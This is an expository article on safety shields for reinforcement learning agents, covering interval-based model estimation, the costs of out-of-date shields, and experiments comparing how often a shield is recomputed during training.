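# When to recompute a safety shield while its environment model is still being learned

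## How a shield is computed from a learned model

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to prefer actions that bring more reward. The errors can be dangerous when the agent steers a drone or a car. A safety shield blocks actions whose computed risk is too high and lets the agent choose among the rest. Computing a shield requires a model of the environment, which describes what each action can lead to and how often. Engineers seldom have an exact model, but they can estimate the missing numbers from the agent's experience. The model then changes throughout training, and a shield computed from an earlier version goes out of date. Recomputing the shield is slow, so someone has to decide when it is worth the time.

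### A floor with a pit

In this example, a robot moves on a three-by-three grid. It starts at the bottom left, its goal is at the bottom right, and the cell between them is a pit. Moves up and down always succeed. The floor tilts towards the bottom edge, so in the upper two rows a move left or right succeeds with probability 0.82, and otherwise the robot slides one cell down. It can reach the goal in four moves by crossing the middle row, directly above the pit, or in six by crossing the top row.

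This floor is a small Markov decision process (MDP). It has states (the cells), actions (the four directions) and, for each state and action, probabilities of the next state. These probabilities depend only on the current cell and the chosen direction, not on how the agent got there. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. An episode is one run of the agent from a start state to an end or reset. A shield is like a policy, but it gives a set of actions for each state, and the agent may take any of them.

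### From forbidden outcomes to a risk limit

The classical shield ignores probabilities. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) computes such shields by solving a safety game, in which an imaginary opponent chooses the result of each action from all its possible outcomes. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The software first marks the bad states as dangerous. It then marks every state in which, whatever the agent does, the opponent can choose an outcome that leads to a dangerous state, and it repeats this step until no new states are marked. The unmarked states form the winning region, and the shield allows exactly the actions whose possible outcomes all lie in that region.

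On the tilted floor, the marking stops at the pit itself, because the robot can always escape upwards from the cell above it. The shield allows only the upward move in that cell, since a sideways move may slide the robot into the pit and a downward move leads straight into it. This blocks the four-move route. Looking ahead matters more when an action commits the agent for some time. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank whose valve, once open, must stay open for at least three seconds while up to 2 litres a second flow in. Their shield forbids opening the valve above a level of 93.

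A classical shield treats a slide with probability 0.18 and a slide with probability one in a billion alike, and where every action carries some risk it has nothing to allow. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) therefore carried the idea over to MDPs with their probabilities intact. The version that matters most here comes from Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, who study shields that change during training. Their shield has a risk limit θ and a horizon of h steps. It allows an action if the probability of staying safe for h steps is at least 1 − θ, on the assumption that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The software computes this probability backwards from the horizon:

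P_h(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) · max P_{h−1}(s′, a′)

Here T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, the sum is over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. P is 0 in any bad state, and it is 1 in every other state once no steps remain.

In the cell above the pit, a move to the right has a score of 0.82 × 1 + 0.18 × 0 = 0.82. A limit of 20% allows the move, because 0.82 exceeds 0.80, but a limit of 5% blocks it. One cell earlier, at the left end of the middle row, the same move has a score of 1, because even if it brings the robot to the edge of the pit, the robot can still go up from there.

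If no action in a state meets the risk limit θ, the shield allows the safest action and any others that score within a small margin κ of its score, so the agent always has an action available. Suppose θ is 5%, κ is 1%, and the actions in a state score 0.900, 0.895 and 0.700. The shield allows the first two, so the agent runs a risk of at least 10% in that state, despite the 5% limit.

### From counts to intervals

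Everything so far has assumed that the value 0.82 is known. In the setting of Brorholt and colleagues, the engineer knows which outcomes each action can have but not how likely they are, so the agent has to estimate the probabilities by counting how often each outcome occurs.

Suppose that during training the robot has moved right from the cell above the pit 185 times and slid into the pit on 37 of those moves. The visit count N(s, a) for that state and action is 185, and the plain estimate of the risk is 37/185 = 0.20. Brorholt and colleagues describe a variant that smooths the estimate by adding imaginary observations of each possible outcome, usually nine. The smoothed estimate here would be 46/203, or about 0.23. Before the first visit, it would be 0.5.

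A point estimate conceals how much data lie behind it: one slide in five tries also gives 0.20. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent observations, supplies the missing margin. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, and Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, both put the half-width of the interval at

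√( ln(2/δ) / (2N) )

where δ is the accepted probability that the interval misses the truth. With δ = 0.05 and N = 185 this comes to √(3.69/370), almost exactly 0.10, so the risk of the move lies between 10% and 30% with at least 95% confidence. The square root makes precision expensive. Halving the interval takes four times the visits, here 740.

A guarantee about the whole model requires every transition's interval to be correct. Galesloot and colleagues therefore divide the total error probability equally among all transitions, which keeps the chance of even one wrong interval within that total. With a total of 10% and 1,000 uncertain transitions, each transition gets δ = 0.0001, and the same 185 visits yield a half-width of 0.16. The half-width grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of transitions, so the method remains usable on larger models. The calculation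 covers one model built from one batch of data, and recomputing the shield many times requires further care.

Hoeffding's interval is also wider than it has to be. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is computed from the exact binomial distribution. For 37 slides in 185 moves, it runs from roughly 14% to 27% at the same 95% level. Brorholt and colleagues default to linearly updating intervals, a method from Suilen and colleagues that starts from a prior interval and treats it as worth between five and ten observations. With a prior of nearly 0 to nearly 1, the same counts give a still narrower interval of about 19% to 24%. These intervals narrow quickly, but the method does not guarantee that the interval contains the true probability after any finite number of visits.

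Whatever the recipe, the result is an interval MDP, a model in which each transition probability is known only to lie between two bounds. The software can read such a model in two ways, and Brorholt and colleagues explain the difference with just the figures above: an action whose risk lies between 10% and 30%, under a limit of 20%. A robust shield takes the worst case within the bounds, 30%, and blocks the action. An optimistic shield takes the best case, 10%, and allows it. (In larger models the software repeats this choice for every state and action while it works backwards from the horizon.)

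The true risk on the tilted floor is 18%, so the robust shield is blocking an acceptable move. If the true risk were 25%, the optimistic shield would be allowing an unacceptable one. More data eventually correct either error, but slowly when the true risk is close to the limit. Even if the estimate stays at exactly 18%, the upper Hoeffding bound drops to the 20% limit only after about 4,600 visits.

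### Once round the loop

Training begins with every count at zero, so each uncertain probability could be almost anything. On the tilted floor, a robust shield computed from this model allows the same actions as the classical shield. As data accumulate, the robust shield becomes more permissive, meaning that it allows more actions.

In the algorithm of Brorholt and colleagues, the agent then usually takes the action it currently rates best among those the shield allows. At one step in twenty, on average, it picks at random from all actions, including the blocked ones. This is deliberate, because a robust shield blocks untried moves as well as those that 5,000 trials have shown to be deadly. If the agent never took blocked actions, an untried move's count would stay at zero, its interval would stay wide and it would stay blocked. Even so, the agent rarely tries any particular blocked action.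 A robot standing above the pit would try the move to the right about once in 80 decisions there, so 4,600 trials would take about 370,000 decisions in that cell.

After each step, the program adds one to the count for the transition just observed, and the agent updates its policy. After a set number of episodes, the program turns the counts into estimates and intervals and computes a new shield from them, which is called resynthesis. The agent then acts under the new shield while the program continues to count transitions.

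Nearly all the computation needed to maintain the shield goes into that update, which Brorholt and colleagues identify as the most computationally demanding operation in their method. Counting takes one addition per step, whereas resynthesis goes through the whole model. According to Könighofer and colleagues, its running time grows in proportion to the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon. A model with 2,000 states, four actions and a horizon of 100 steps requires 800,000 evaluations of the formula for P. If the shield is robust, each evaluation also includes a small search for the worst case.

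Computing a shield is still quick on small models. Alshiekh and colleagues needed less than two seconds for each of their grid-world shields. That hardly matters when engineers compute the shield once, before training, but spending two seconds to recompute it after each of 10,000 episodes would add about five and a half hours.

### What the shield guarantees

A shield's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model. If the model omits a real transition or gives it too small a probability, the shield will treat dangerous actions as safe. Könighofer and colleagues list this among the basic limits of the method. The problem affects every run with a learned model, because the estimated probabilities are always somewhat wrong.

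Intervals partly solve this problem. Galesloot and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every action their robust shield allows also respects the limit in the true MDP. The proof assumes that the engineer knows which transitions exist and that every state has at least one action within the limit. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues found supporting evidence in experiments with shields built from simulator data, using two variants each of three environments and between 10 and 20,000 samples per state and action. Shields based on point estimates often missed the required safety probability at small and moderate sample sizes, while the robust shields met it. With too few samples, however, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no robust shield could satisfy the requirement. Each safety figure is based on three random seeds and 15 evaluation episodes, which is enough to reveal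 a gross failure but not to estimate a rate precisely.

Even with a perfect model, the shields of Brorholt and colleagues and Galesloot and colleagues do not bound the risk of a whole run. They are memoryless, meaning that they judge each action from the current state onwards and keep no record of risks already taken. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is a problem with a chain of three states. In each of the first two states, the agent can either move on safely or take an action with a 10% chance of disaster. The third state carries an unavoidable 10% chance of disaster.

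With a limit of 20%, the shield allows the risky action in the first state, where it scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%, including the unavoidable danger at the end. The risky action in the second state also scores 19%, so the shield allows it too. An agent that takes both faces a total risk of 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%, and the excess over the limit grows with the length of the run. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, a shield with a limit of 10% allows a 10% gamble at each of four steps, for a total risk of 34%. They accept this, arguing that shields that count past risks tend to be conservative and hard to compute.

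Heck and colleagues also prove that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which no shield can both keep every policy within the limit and leave every safe policy unchanged. This is because a policy's total risk depends on what it would have done on paths the run did not take, but a shield can use only the path the run took.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this problem by starting each run with a violation budget equal to the total permitted risk. With every action, the agent also assigns a remaining budget to each possible next state. The shield accepts the action and the assigned budgets only if the worst-case average of those budgets does not exceed the current budget. This does bound the risk of the whole run, provided the true probabilities lie within the model's bounds.

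### The decision that remains

The loop does not specify when to recompute the shield. Between computations, the agent acts under a stale shield, which is one that remains in force after newer data become available. A shield's age is the number of steps since the software froze the data used to compute it.

The program can always read the current visit counts, the counts used to compute the current shield, the shield's age, and the time the last resynthesis took. It cannot access the true transition probabilities, so it cannot calculate the shield's true error. At the end of each step or episode, the program must use the available data to choose whether to recompute the shield or keep it.

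Recomputing the shield frequently takes more computing time and makes learning less stable. Könighofer and colleagues point out that the usual convergence results for reinforcement learning apply to shielded agents only as long as the shield stays fixed. But a shield that is rarely recomputed may block actions that newer data would show to be safe, or allow actions that the data would show to be unsafe. Except on its random steps, the agent gathers data only where the shield lets it go, so a delay in allowing a safe action also delays learning about what lies beyond it.

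## What an out-of-date shield costs in safety and reward

An out-of-date shield lowers reward when it blocks safe actions and reduces safety when it allows dangerous ones. Which error matters more depends on whether the environment itself is changing and on how the software treats uncertainty in the model. Few experiments measure either effect directly for shields. Most of the theory is about policies in ordinary reinforcement learning, and applying it to shields takes some calculation.

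### When the environment stays the same

A robust shield's guarantee holds as long as the true probabilities lie within the model's bounds. If the environment never changes, bounds that were correct when the shield was computed stay correct. The safety theorem of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore does not depend on the shield's age, and delay reduces only reward. There is still a small chance that the bounds were wrong from the start. Waiting to recompute the shield does not raise that chance, but it prolongs any such error.

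A shield that uses a point estimate, or the best case within the bounds, has no such protection. Suppose the move above the pit has a true risk of 25%, the limit is 20% and the shield uses the best case. Even if the estimate stays at exactly 25%, the lower Hoeffding bound rises to 20% only after about 740 attempts. A program that recomputes the shield after every attempt blocks the move at that point. A program that recomputes it after every 1,000 attempts lets the robot try the move about 260 more times, and about 65 of those attempts end in the pit.

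Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, analyse a method similar to the optimistic shield. Each action has an unknown average cost, and the total violation sums every excess over a threshold, with no credit for costs below it. An action stays available until the lower confidence bound on its cost passes the threshold, or until it has led to a state with no acceptable action left. The program recomputes the available actions before every episode. For S states, A actions and K episodes of H steps, the total violation grows no faster than H√(SAK), apart from logarithmic factors and a term that hardly depends on K. The average violation per episode therefore shrinks as training goes on. If every action over the threshold exceeds it by at least a fixed amount, the total hardly grows with K.

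The theorem does not cover recomputing the shield less often, but the extra violation is easy to bound. Zuo and colleagues keep separate counts for each step of the episode, so a combination of state, action and step can occur only once per episode. Recomputing every u episodes therefore allows fewer than u further uses of a combination after there is enough data to rule it out. With u = 1,000 and an excess of 0.05 per use, each combination adds less than 50 to the total violation.

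### When the environment drifts

If the robot's wheels wear down, so that it slides a little more often as time passes, even a robust shield loses its guarantee as it ages.

The usual measure of change is the total variation distance between two distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. For a move with two outcomes, this is the change in the probability of a slide, so risks of 18% and 21% are 0.03 apart.

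Let every transition distribution in the real environment lie within a distance ε of the model, and let the agent follow the same policy in both. Picture two copies of the robot, one in the model and one on the real floor, starting in the same cell. As long as they share a cell, their distributions over the next cell overlap by at least 1 − ε, so suitably matched random draws keep them together with at least that probability. After h steps they have stayed together throughout with probability at least (1 − ε)^h. Only if they have separated can one have fallen into the pit and the other not. Hence

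difference in h-step risk ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^h ≤ hε

This is a version of the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 to bound the error in a policy's expected reward under a slightly wrong model. The overlap argument comes from *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024), which uses it to derive the tightest possible bound on that error. That paper measures model error by the full sum of absolute differences, so ε/2 in its formulas corresponds to ε here. The result also holds for a shield's scores, because a shield rates an action by the risk of its safest continuation. If no continuation's risk changes by more than hε, the lowest risk among them can't change by more than hε either.

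If each distribution moves by at most ρ per step, then after τ steps it lies within ε + ρτ of the model, and the bound becomes h(ε + ρτ). With h = 20, ρ = 10⁻⁶ and τ = 1,000, the drift adds at most 20 × 0.001 = 0.02 to the risk. Further drift during the 20 steps of look-ahead adds less than 0.0002.

The same formula gives a maximum age. An engineer who can tolerate an extra risk of m may keep the shield for at most

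τ_max = (m/h − ε) / ρ

steps. For a robust shield, ε drops out, because the worst case within the bounds already covers the estimation error at the time of the freeze. To keep the risk of each allowed action below 5%, the engineer can compute a robust shield with a limit of 3% and replace it within 1,000 steps. A horizon of 100 steps, the default in the experiments of Brorholt and colleagues, would reduce that to 200.

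The formula is nearly useless for a point estimate, because an estimation error of 0.001 uses up the allowance of 0.02 before any drift occurs. By Hoeffding's inequality, reaching even that accuracy takes about 1.8 million visits.

The bound is cautious because it assumes that every step can go wrong. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a form of the lemma that averages the model error over the states and actions the policy visits, so drift elsewhere does not affect the bound. Suppose all the slide probabilities on the tilted floor rise from 0.18 to 0.23. With h = 20, the general bound on the extra risk is 1, which is uninformative because a probability can't rise by more than 1. On the middle route, the robot makes only about 2.2 sideways moves per episode, so weighting the error by visits lowers the bound to 0.11. The true increase is 0.05, because only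 one of those moves can end in the pit.

Robust shields can also tolerate drift. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) treats transition probabilities that change from step to step but always stay within one fixed set. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues guard against this kind of change, since their imaginary adversary may pick new probabilities after every step. Drift inside the bounds therefore does not invalidate the shield. If the software widens each interval by ρτ on both sides, the shield remains valid up to about age τ, but it becomes less permissive. For example, with a drift of ρ = 10⁻⁶ per step and an age of τ = 50,000 steps, a range of 10–30% widens to 5–35%.

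The data are also older than the shield. If the robot made its 185 crossings over 50,000 steps, the floor's slide probability may have differed by 0.05 at the time of the oldest ones. The interval then covers the average of past slide probabilities, which may differ from the present one by up to 0.025 if the crossings were evenly spread. *Learning and Planning for Time-Varying MDPs Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2019) proposes an estimator for this case that combines past observations with a known limit on the rate of change.

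Musavi and Ornik (2026), in *Dynamic Regret in Time-varying MDPs with Intermittent Information*, build on that estimator to study an agent that can update its model and policy only at certain times. They show that the main part of the reward lost between updates grows linearly with the length of the interval and with the rate of drift. The loss is smaller in environments where the effects of early mistakes fade quickly. The bound is probably too high for a stale shield, because their agent must act on an old observation of its position and an old policy, whereas a shielded agent sees its current state and keeps learning.

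Both results require a known limit on the drift per step. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a looser measure, the variation budget, which is the total change over training. A budget of 0.1 could cover 100,000 steps of wear at 10⁻⁶ per step, or a single oil spill that causes the whole change at once, and no maximum age for the shield protects the robot from the spill.

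*Fear Field* (Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues, 2023) measured what happens when the environment changes suddenly. A robot crossed a 10-by-10 grid with 16 holes, under a shield that used a small neural network to predict the robot's next cell. After 350 episodes, the researchers changed the floor so that every action moved the robot two cells instead of one. The shielded robot had never fallen into a hole before the change, but it began falling immediately afterward. It stopped only once the network had learned the new movement, which first required collecting 1,000 samples.

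Over 50 trials, the rate of unsafe states was 0.77% without a shield and 0.016% with one. A variant that kept the robot away from the holes by a distance equal to the latest prediction error reduced the rate to 0.0018%. These rates are averages over whole tests, so they understate the danger just after the change. The grid was also deterministic, so the experiment provides little evidence about shields that must estimate probabilities.

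In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025), the shield infers the current dynamics while the agent acts. The paper's analysis relates the average rate of safety costs to the shield's prediction error.

### What a blocked action costs in reward

Suppose the robot gains 10 points for reaching the goal on the tilted floor and loses 1 for each move, and the pit ends the episode without the 10 points. The crossing's true risk is 18%, below the 20% limit, so a shield computed from the true model would allow it. The middle route averages 3.94 points, and the best detour through the top row averages 3.12. While a robust shield still blocks the crossing, the robot therefore averages 0.82 fewer points per episode.

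Musavi and Ornik show that, in general, the expected reward lost in a run is the sum, over all steps, of the difference in value between the best action and the action taken, assuming the best possible behaviour afterwards. In the cell above the pit, moving right is worth 6.38 points and moving up is worth 5.71, so each blocked crossing reduces the expected reward by 0.67. A robot that takes its detour from this cell passes through it 1.22 times per episode on average, because it sometimes slides back down. The expected loss per episode is therefore 0.67 × 1.22, which is again 0.82 points.

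Only part of this loss comes from the shield's age. The robot needs about 370,000 decisions in that cell before it has enough data for a shield to allow the move. Until then, even a shield recomputed after every step would block the crossing, and the robot would lose roughly 250,000 points in total. If the next resynthesis comes 1,000 decisions after that, the delay adds about 670 points to the loss. Narrower intervals or more exploration would reduce the loss far more here than a better resynthesis schedule.

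A delay in recomputing the shield makes up a larger share of the wait when the true risk is far from the limit. At a risk of 2%, 57 visits are enough to clear the crossing, and they take about 4,600 decisions. A delay of 1,000 decisions is then nearly a fifth of the total wait.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give a general bound on the reward lost to uncertainty. Suppose the total reward of a run always lies between −B and B. Apart from a term for numerical error, the best policy their shield permits falls short of the best safe policy by at most

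2B · ηL / (g + ηL)

Here η is the largest total variation distance between a true distribution and any distribution the model's bounds permit. L is an upper bound on the expected time until the run has either failed or become permanently safe, and g is the margin by which the safest policy exceeds the requirement in the worst case. With L = 10 and g = 0.1, the bound is 1.8B when η = 0.1, barely better than the trivial bound of 2B, and 0.18B when η = 0.001.

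A shield computed from a quarter of the current data has intervals and an η about twice as large as one computed from all of it. When η is small, the bound on the lost reward is also about twice as large. So in a static environment, how much the data has grown since the last computation is a better guide to the harm from delay than the number of steps.

These calculations leave out the reward lost when the shield changes. Brorholt and colleagues found that reward fell temporarily after shield updates in three of their five test environments, most clearly after the first update. A new shield changes which actions are available, so the agent has to relearn its policy. Partly for this reason, a more recent shield does not always increase reward during training, and in some of their experiments agents with longer delays finished with better policies.

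### Regret against which policy

Regret is the reward lost relative to some best policy. For a shielded agent, that policy could be the best one that a shield with perfect knowledge would allow, or the best one with no shield at all.

On the tilted floor with a limit of 20%, the best shielded policy and the unshielded optimum both cross the middle row and earn 3.94 points, so a robot that still takes the detour has a regret of 0.82 per episode against either. With a limit of 5%, even a shield computed from a perfect model blocks the crossing, so the best shielded policy is the detour. A robot that takes it has no regret against that policy but still loses 0.82 per episode against the unshielded optimum. This loss comes from the safety requirement, so recomputing the shield more often cannot reduce it.

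Brorholt and colleagues report results for an environment called gravity, where the agent earns points for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well and must not crash into it. The unshielded agent's final policy earned 30.35 points on average, but 99.2% of its episodes were unsafe. An agent with a shield computed from the true probabilities earned 19.86, with 4.5% of episodes unsafe. An agent with a learned shield updated every 1,000 episodes earned 8.27, with 3.9% unsafe. That is 11.59 points less than with the true-probability shield and 22.08 less than with no shield. These gaps only approximate the two regrets, because they compare policies the agents had learned, not the best possible ones.

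The shielded standard is the right one for comparing schedules because it leaves out the part of regret that no schedule can change. But regret measured this way can be negative, so a regret figure alone could make an unsafe schedule look good. Under a 5% risk limit, a stale optimistic shield that still allows the crossing lets the robot earn 0.82 points more per episode than the best permitted policy, at a risk of 18%. Something similar seems to have happened in Brorholt and colleagues' aircraft environment, where the agent with the learned shield earned slightly more than the one with the perfect shield by taking slightly more risk. Zuo and colleagues also use this standard, and report regret and violation separately.

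When the environment drifts, the best policy changes too. Musavi and Ornik and *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* therefore use dynamic regret, which compares the agent with the best policy for the environment as it changes. For a shielded agent, the natural comparison is with the best policy under a shield always computed from the true current probabilities.

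### Why a blocked action can stay blocked

The costs so far assume that new data keep arriving, but they may not for a blocked action. Suppose the robot has tried the crossing 20 times, and the program computes a shield from the plain point estimate with a limit of 20%. The true risk is 18%, so the crossing is acceptable. But there is a 28% chance that five or more of the 20 attempts ended in a slide, which would put the estimate at 25% or higher and make the shield block the move. If the robot never takes blocked actions, the count then stays at 20, and each resynthesis uses the same numbers and blocks the move again, however often the program runs it.

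The opposite error, wrongly allowing a dangerous action, tends to correct itself. If the agent keeps taking the action, the slides accumulate until the estimated risk rises above the limit. A delay in recomputing the shield allows more slides before the error is corrected, but does not prevent the correction.

Brorholt and colleagues observed the problem in experiments where the shield restricted even the random steps. The agents eventually stopped trying new actions once the shield had found one acceptable route. That route was good enough in some environments, but in gravity and in antlion, where an ant has to walk round a predator, the restriction kept the agents from finding better ones. Letting the random steps ignore the shield allows the agents to collect new data again, at some risk.

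The same loop can also reduce safety. In the aircraft environment, the robust shield often found no action within the limit and fell back on the ones that looked safest. Those were mostly the actions with the most data, because rarely tried actions have wide intervals and therefore high worst-case risk. The shield kept the agent on a familiar but imperfect route even though a safer one may have existed.

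After the environment changes, an outdated model can prevent the robot from collecting the data needed to correct it. In two of Odriozola-Olalde and colleagues' 50 trials, the robot never recovered when the floor returned to normal. It kept falling into a hole because its model was wrong, and the episodes were too short to supply that data.

Optimism also allows exploration. The algorithm of Zuo and colleagues keeps every safe action available throughout training with high probability. In a drifting environment, an optimistic shield can achieve a similar effect by widening its intervals as the data age. If the interval for an action's risk is 25% to 45%, an optimistic shield with a limit of 20% blocks the action. At a drift of 10⁻⁶ per step, the lower bound reaches 20% after 50,000 steps, and the shield allows the action again. A robust shield with the same widening only becomes stricter.

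Exploration causes some losses however the shield's recomputation is scheduled. Zuo and colleagues prove, for a simple family of MDPs, that recognising an unsafe action takes on the order of 1/gap² trials, where the gap is the amount by which the action's cost exceeds the threshold. If the danger appears only after a rare transition with probability q, the number of trials grows by a factor of 1/q. They also construct MDPs in which any learning algorithm loses reward while it learns which actions are safe, even if the safe policies' rewards do not vary.

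*Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (2026) quantifies the trade-off in a simpler setting without states, where the learner sees only noisy measurements of a safety constraint. If a learner guarantees an expected total violation of at most V over T rounds, with noise of standard deviation σ, the regret it can guarantee is no better than

(T/4) · exp(−4V² / (σ²T))

Over T = 10,000 rounds with noise level σ = 1, the minimum regret is about 46 with a violation budget of 100 and about 920 with a budget of 50. The learner in this setting can update after every round, so this loss comes entirely from noise. Any delay in recomputing a shield would add to it.

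## Recomputing at fixed intervals

The simplest schedule recomputes the shield after a fixed period of u episodes or steps, regardless of the new data. The engineer only has to choose u, and the program doesn't need to test whether the model has changed. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues don't need a period because they learn the model first and build the shield once, before training the policy.

### The algorithm line by line

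The algorithm of Brorholt and colleagues takes a transition graph, which lists the possible next states for each state and action but not their probabilities. The engineer also supplies the reward function, the set of safe states, a method for turning counts into estimates, the shield's settings θ, κ and h, and the period u. The agent can start an episode and take steps, but it can't jump to a state of its choice.

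Lines 1 and 2 create an empty policy and set all transition counts to zero. The policy comes from Q-learning, a standard method that stores a number Q(s, a) for every state and action, an estimate of the future reward after taking action a in state s. After a step with reward r that leads to state s′, the program moves this number towards what it has just observed:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′))

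The maximum is over the actions a′ in the next state. Brorholt and colleagues set the learning rate α to 0.1, so each update closes a tenth of the gap, and the discount factor γ to 0.9, so later rewards count for less. They also subtract a penalty from r for unsafe states, which discourages the agent from entering them independently of the shield.

Line 3 starts a loop over the episodes, numbered from 0. Line 4 checks whether the episode number is a multiple of u. If it is, line 5 turns the counts into a model and line 6 computes a shield from it. Zero is a multiple of every number, so the program computes the first shield before the agent takes any steps. The program checks only between episodes, so the set of allowed actions never changes during an episode.

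Lines 7 to 13 run one episode. At each step, with probability 0.05, the agent picks at random from all actions, including those the shield blocks. Otherwise it takes the allowed action with the highest Q. Line 14 updates Q, and line 15 adds one to the count for the observed transition. After the last episode, line 16 returns the final policy, shield and model.

The antlion runs that Brorholt and colleagues mapped state by state lasted 10,000 episodes. In a run of that length, a period of 250 episodes gives 40 shields, a period of 1,000 gives ten, and a period of 2,000 gives five. The program does not recompute the shield at the end of a run. With a period of 1,000, the last shield therefore comes just before episode 9,000, and the final 1,000 episodes improve the policy but do not affect the shield.

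### Five periods in five environments

Brorholt and colleagues ran 21 configurations of their method, 100 times each. To compare periods, they changed only u and kept the default shield, which is robust and has linearly updating intervals, a risk limit of 5% and a horizon of 100 steps.

In the aircraft environment (1,665 states), the agent must keep a minimum vertical distance from another plane, which changes altitude at random. In antlion (400 states), the ant slips towards the predator more often as it gets closer. Sinkholes (400 states) has several goals with different rewards, and holes between them. In crossroads (202 states), the agent chooses at the start between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a risk at every step. In gravity, the largest with 2,000 states, later checkpoints are riskier, and the agent can leave early through an exit.

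After training, the researchers measured the final policy's average reward over 1,000 episodes. They calculated its risk, the probability of an unsafe episode, from the true model using PRISM, a program for analysing such models. Each cell below gives the mean reward followed by the mean risk over the 100 runs. Each column is for one period u, measured in episodes.

| Environment | u = 250 | u = 500 | u = 1,000 | u = 1,500 | u = 2,000 |
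|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 14.94 / 12.9% | 14.99 / 10.5% | 14.89 / 8.3% | 14.81 / 7.8% | 14.72 / 7.0% |
| Antlion | −10.74 / 9.7% | −10.46 / 11.0% | 5.27 / 4.5% | 6.17 / 3.7% | 6.06 / 4.0% |
| Sinkholes | 78.71 / 5.4% | 84.78 / 4.1% | 57.05 / 3.6% | 54.40 / 3.6% | 57.93 / 3.6% |
| Crossroads | 5.12 / 0.0% | 5.12 / 0.0% | 5.12 / 0.0% | 5.12 / 0.0% | 5.12 / 0.0% |
| Gravity | −2.32 / 0.0% | 2.95 / 1.9% | 8.27 / 3.9% | 11.02 / 3.5% | 12.92 / 8.2% |

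In antlion, short periods gave lower rewards and higher risk. Lengthening the period from 500 to 1,000 episodes raised the reward by almost 16 points and cut the risk by more than half. In aircraft, longer periods reduced the risk from 12.9% to 7.0% and the reward by only 0.22 points. In gravity, the reward rose by 15 points as the period grew, but the risk rose from zero to 8.2%. In sinkholes, the reward was highest with a period of 500 episodes and much lower with periods of 1,000 or more. In crossroads, the period made no difference because the agent took the safe road every time.

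Suppose the highest acceptable risk for a whole episode is 5%, a limit this kind of shield does not guarantee. The best period is then 1,500 for antlion and gravity and 500 for sinkholes, while no period meets this limit for aircraft. Brorholt and colleagues likewise conclude that no single period is preferable across the environments. The table gives no measure of spread, so small differences, such as 57.05 against 57.93 in sinkholes, may be due to chance.

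The table also covers only the final policies. It omits the number of accidents during training at each period, which would matter a great deal to someone training a robot in the real world.

A period counted in episodes also yields a different amount of data in each environment. An aircraft episode ends after 20 steps, so 1,000 episodes supply at most 20,000 observations, about 12 per state. A crossroads episode lasts about 100 steps, so the same period can supply around 500 observations per state. This difference alone makes one value of u unlikely to suit both.

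### Why more frequent updates can do harm

Updating a shield more often can produce worse policies, even though a shield computed from more data should be better. One likely reason is that the agent has to relearn after each new shield, which lowered rewards most after the first update. Brorholt and colleagues also measured how often the shield had to fall back on the safest-looking actions because none met the risk limit. This happened at most decisions before the first update, but after one or two updates it was uncommon everywhere except in aircraft. They interpret this to mean that the first update changes the shield so much that the agent is effectively in a different environment.

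This is plausible because Q-learning corrects its values slowly. At a learning rate of 0.1, the agent needs 22 visits to close 90% of the gap between an old value and the correct one. With four actions, the agent takes a blocked one only about once in 80 decisions, so that action's value may still be badly wrong when the shield first allows it.

Relearning may also explain the differences between periods, but no experiment isolated its effect. The comparison may even exaggerate that effect, because in a run of 10,000 episodes, an agent with a period of 250 has only 250 episodes to adapt to its last shield before the evaluation, while an agent with a period of 2,000 has 2,000. A fairer test would give every agent the same number of episodes with its last shield.

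Early data can also commit the agent to a mediocre route, as in aircraft. Brorholt and colleagues use this to explain why robust shields sometimes led to riskier policies than optimistic ones, not to explain the effect of the recomputation period. But the explanation also fits the aircraft results in the table, where risk was highest when the first update came earliest.

The timing of a recomputation could affect which routes the shield allows. Suppose an agent can choose between route A, with a true risk of 10%, and route B, with a true risk of 5%. After 250 episodes it has tried A 50 times with 5 accidents and B 20 times with 1 accident. With linearly updating intervals and the default settings, the worst-case risk is the number of accidents plus 10, divided by the number of tries plus 10. That gives 25% for A and 37% for B. Neither meets a limit of 5%, so the shield falls back on the route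 with the lower worst-case risk and allows only A.

If the first update comes after 2,000 episodes instead, and the agent has kept trying the routes in the same proportion, it has 400 tries of A with 40 accidents and 160 tries of B with 8. The worst-case risks are now 12.2% for A and 10.6% for B, and the shield allows only B. The agent with the early update would eventually correct its mistake, since it still tries B on random steps. But with two routes, it tries B in only one decision in 40, and it would take about 5,000 more decisions before B's worst-case risk came close enough to A's for the shield to allow B.

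In this example, the early first update causes the harm, not the short gaps between later updates. The experiments can't separate the two because u sets both. A run that waited 2,000 episodes for its first update and then updated every 250 would show which matters more.

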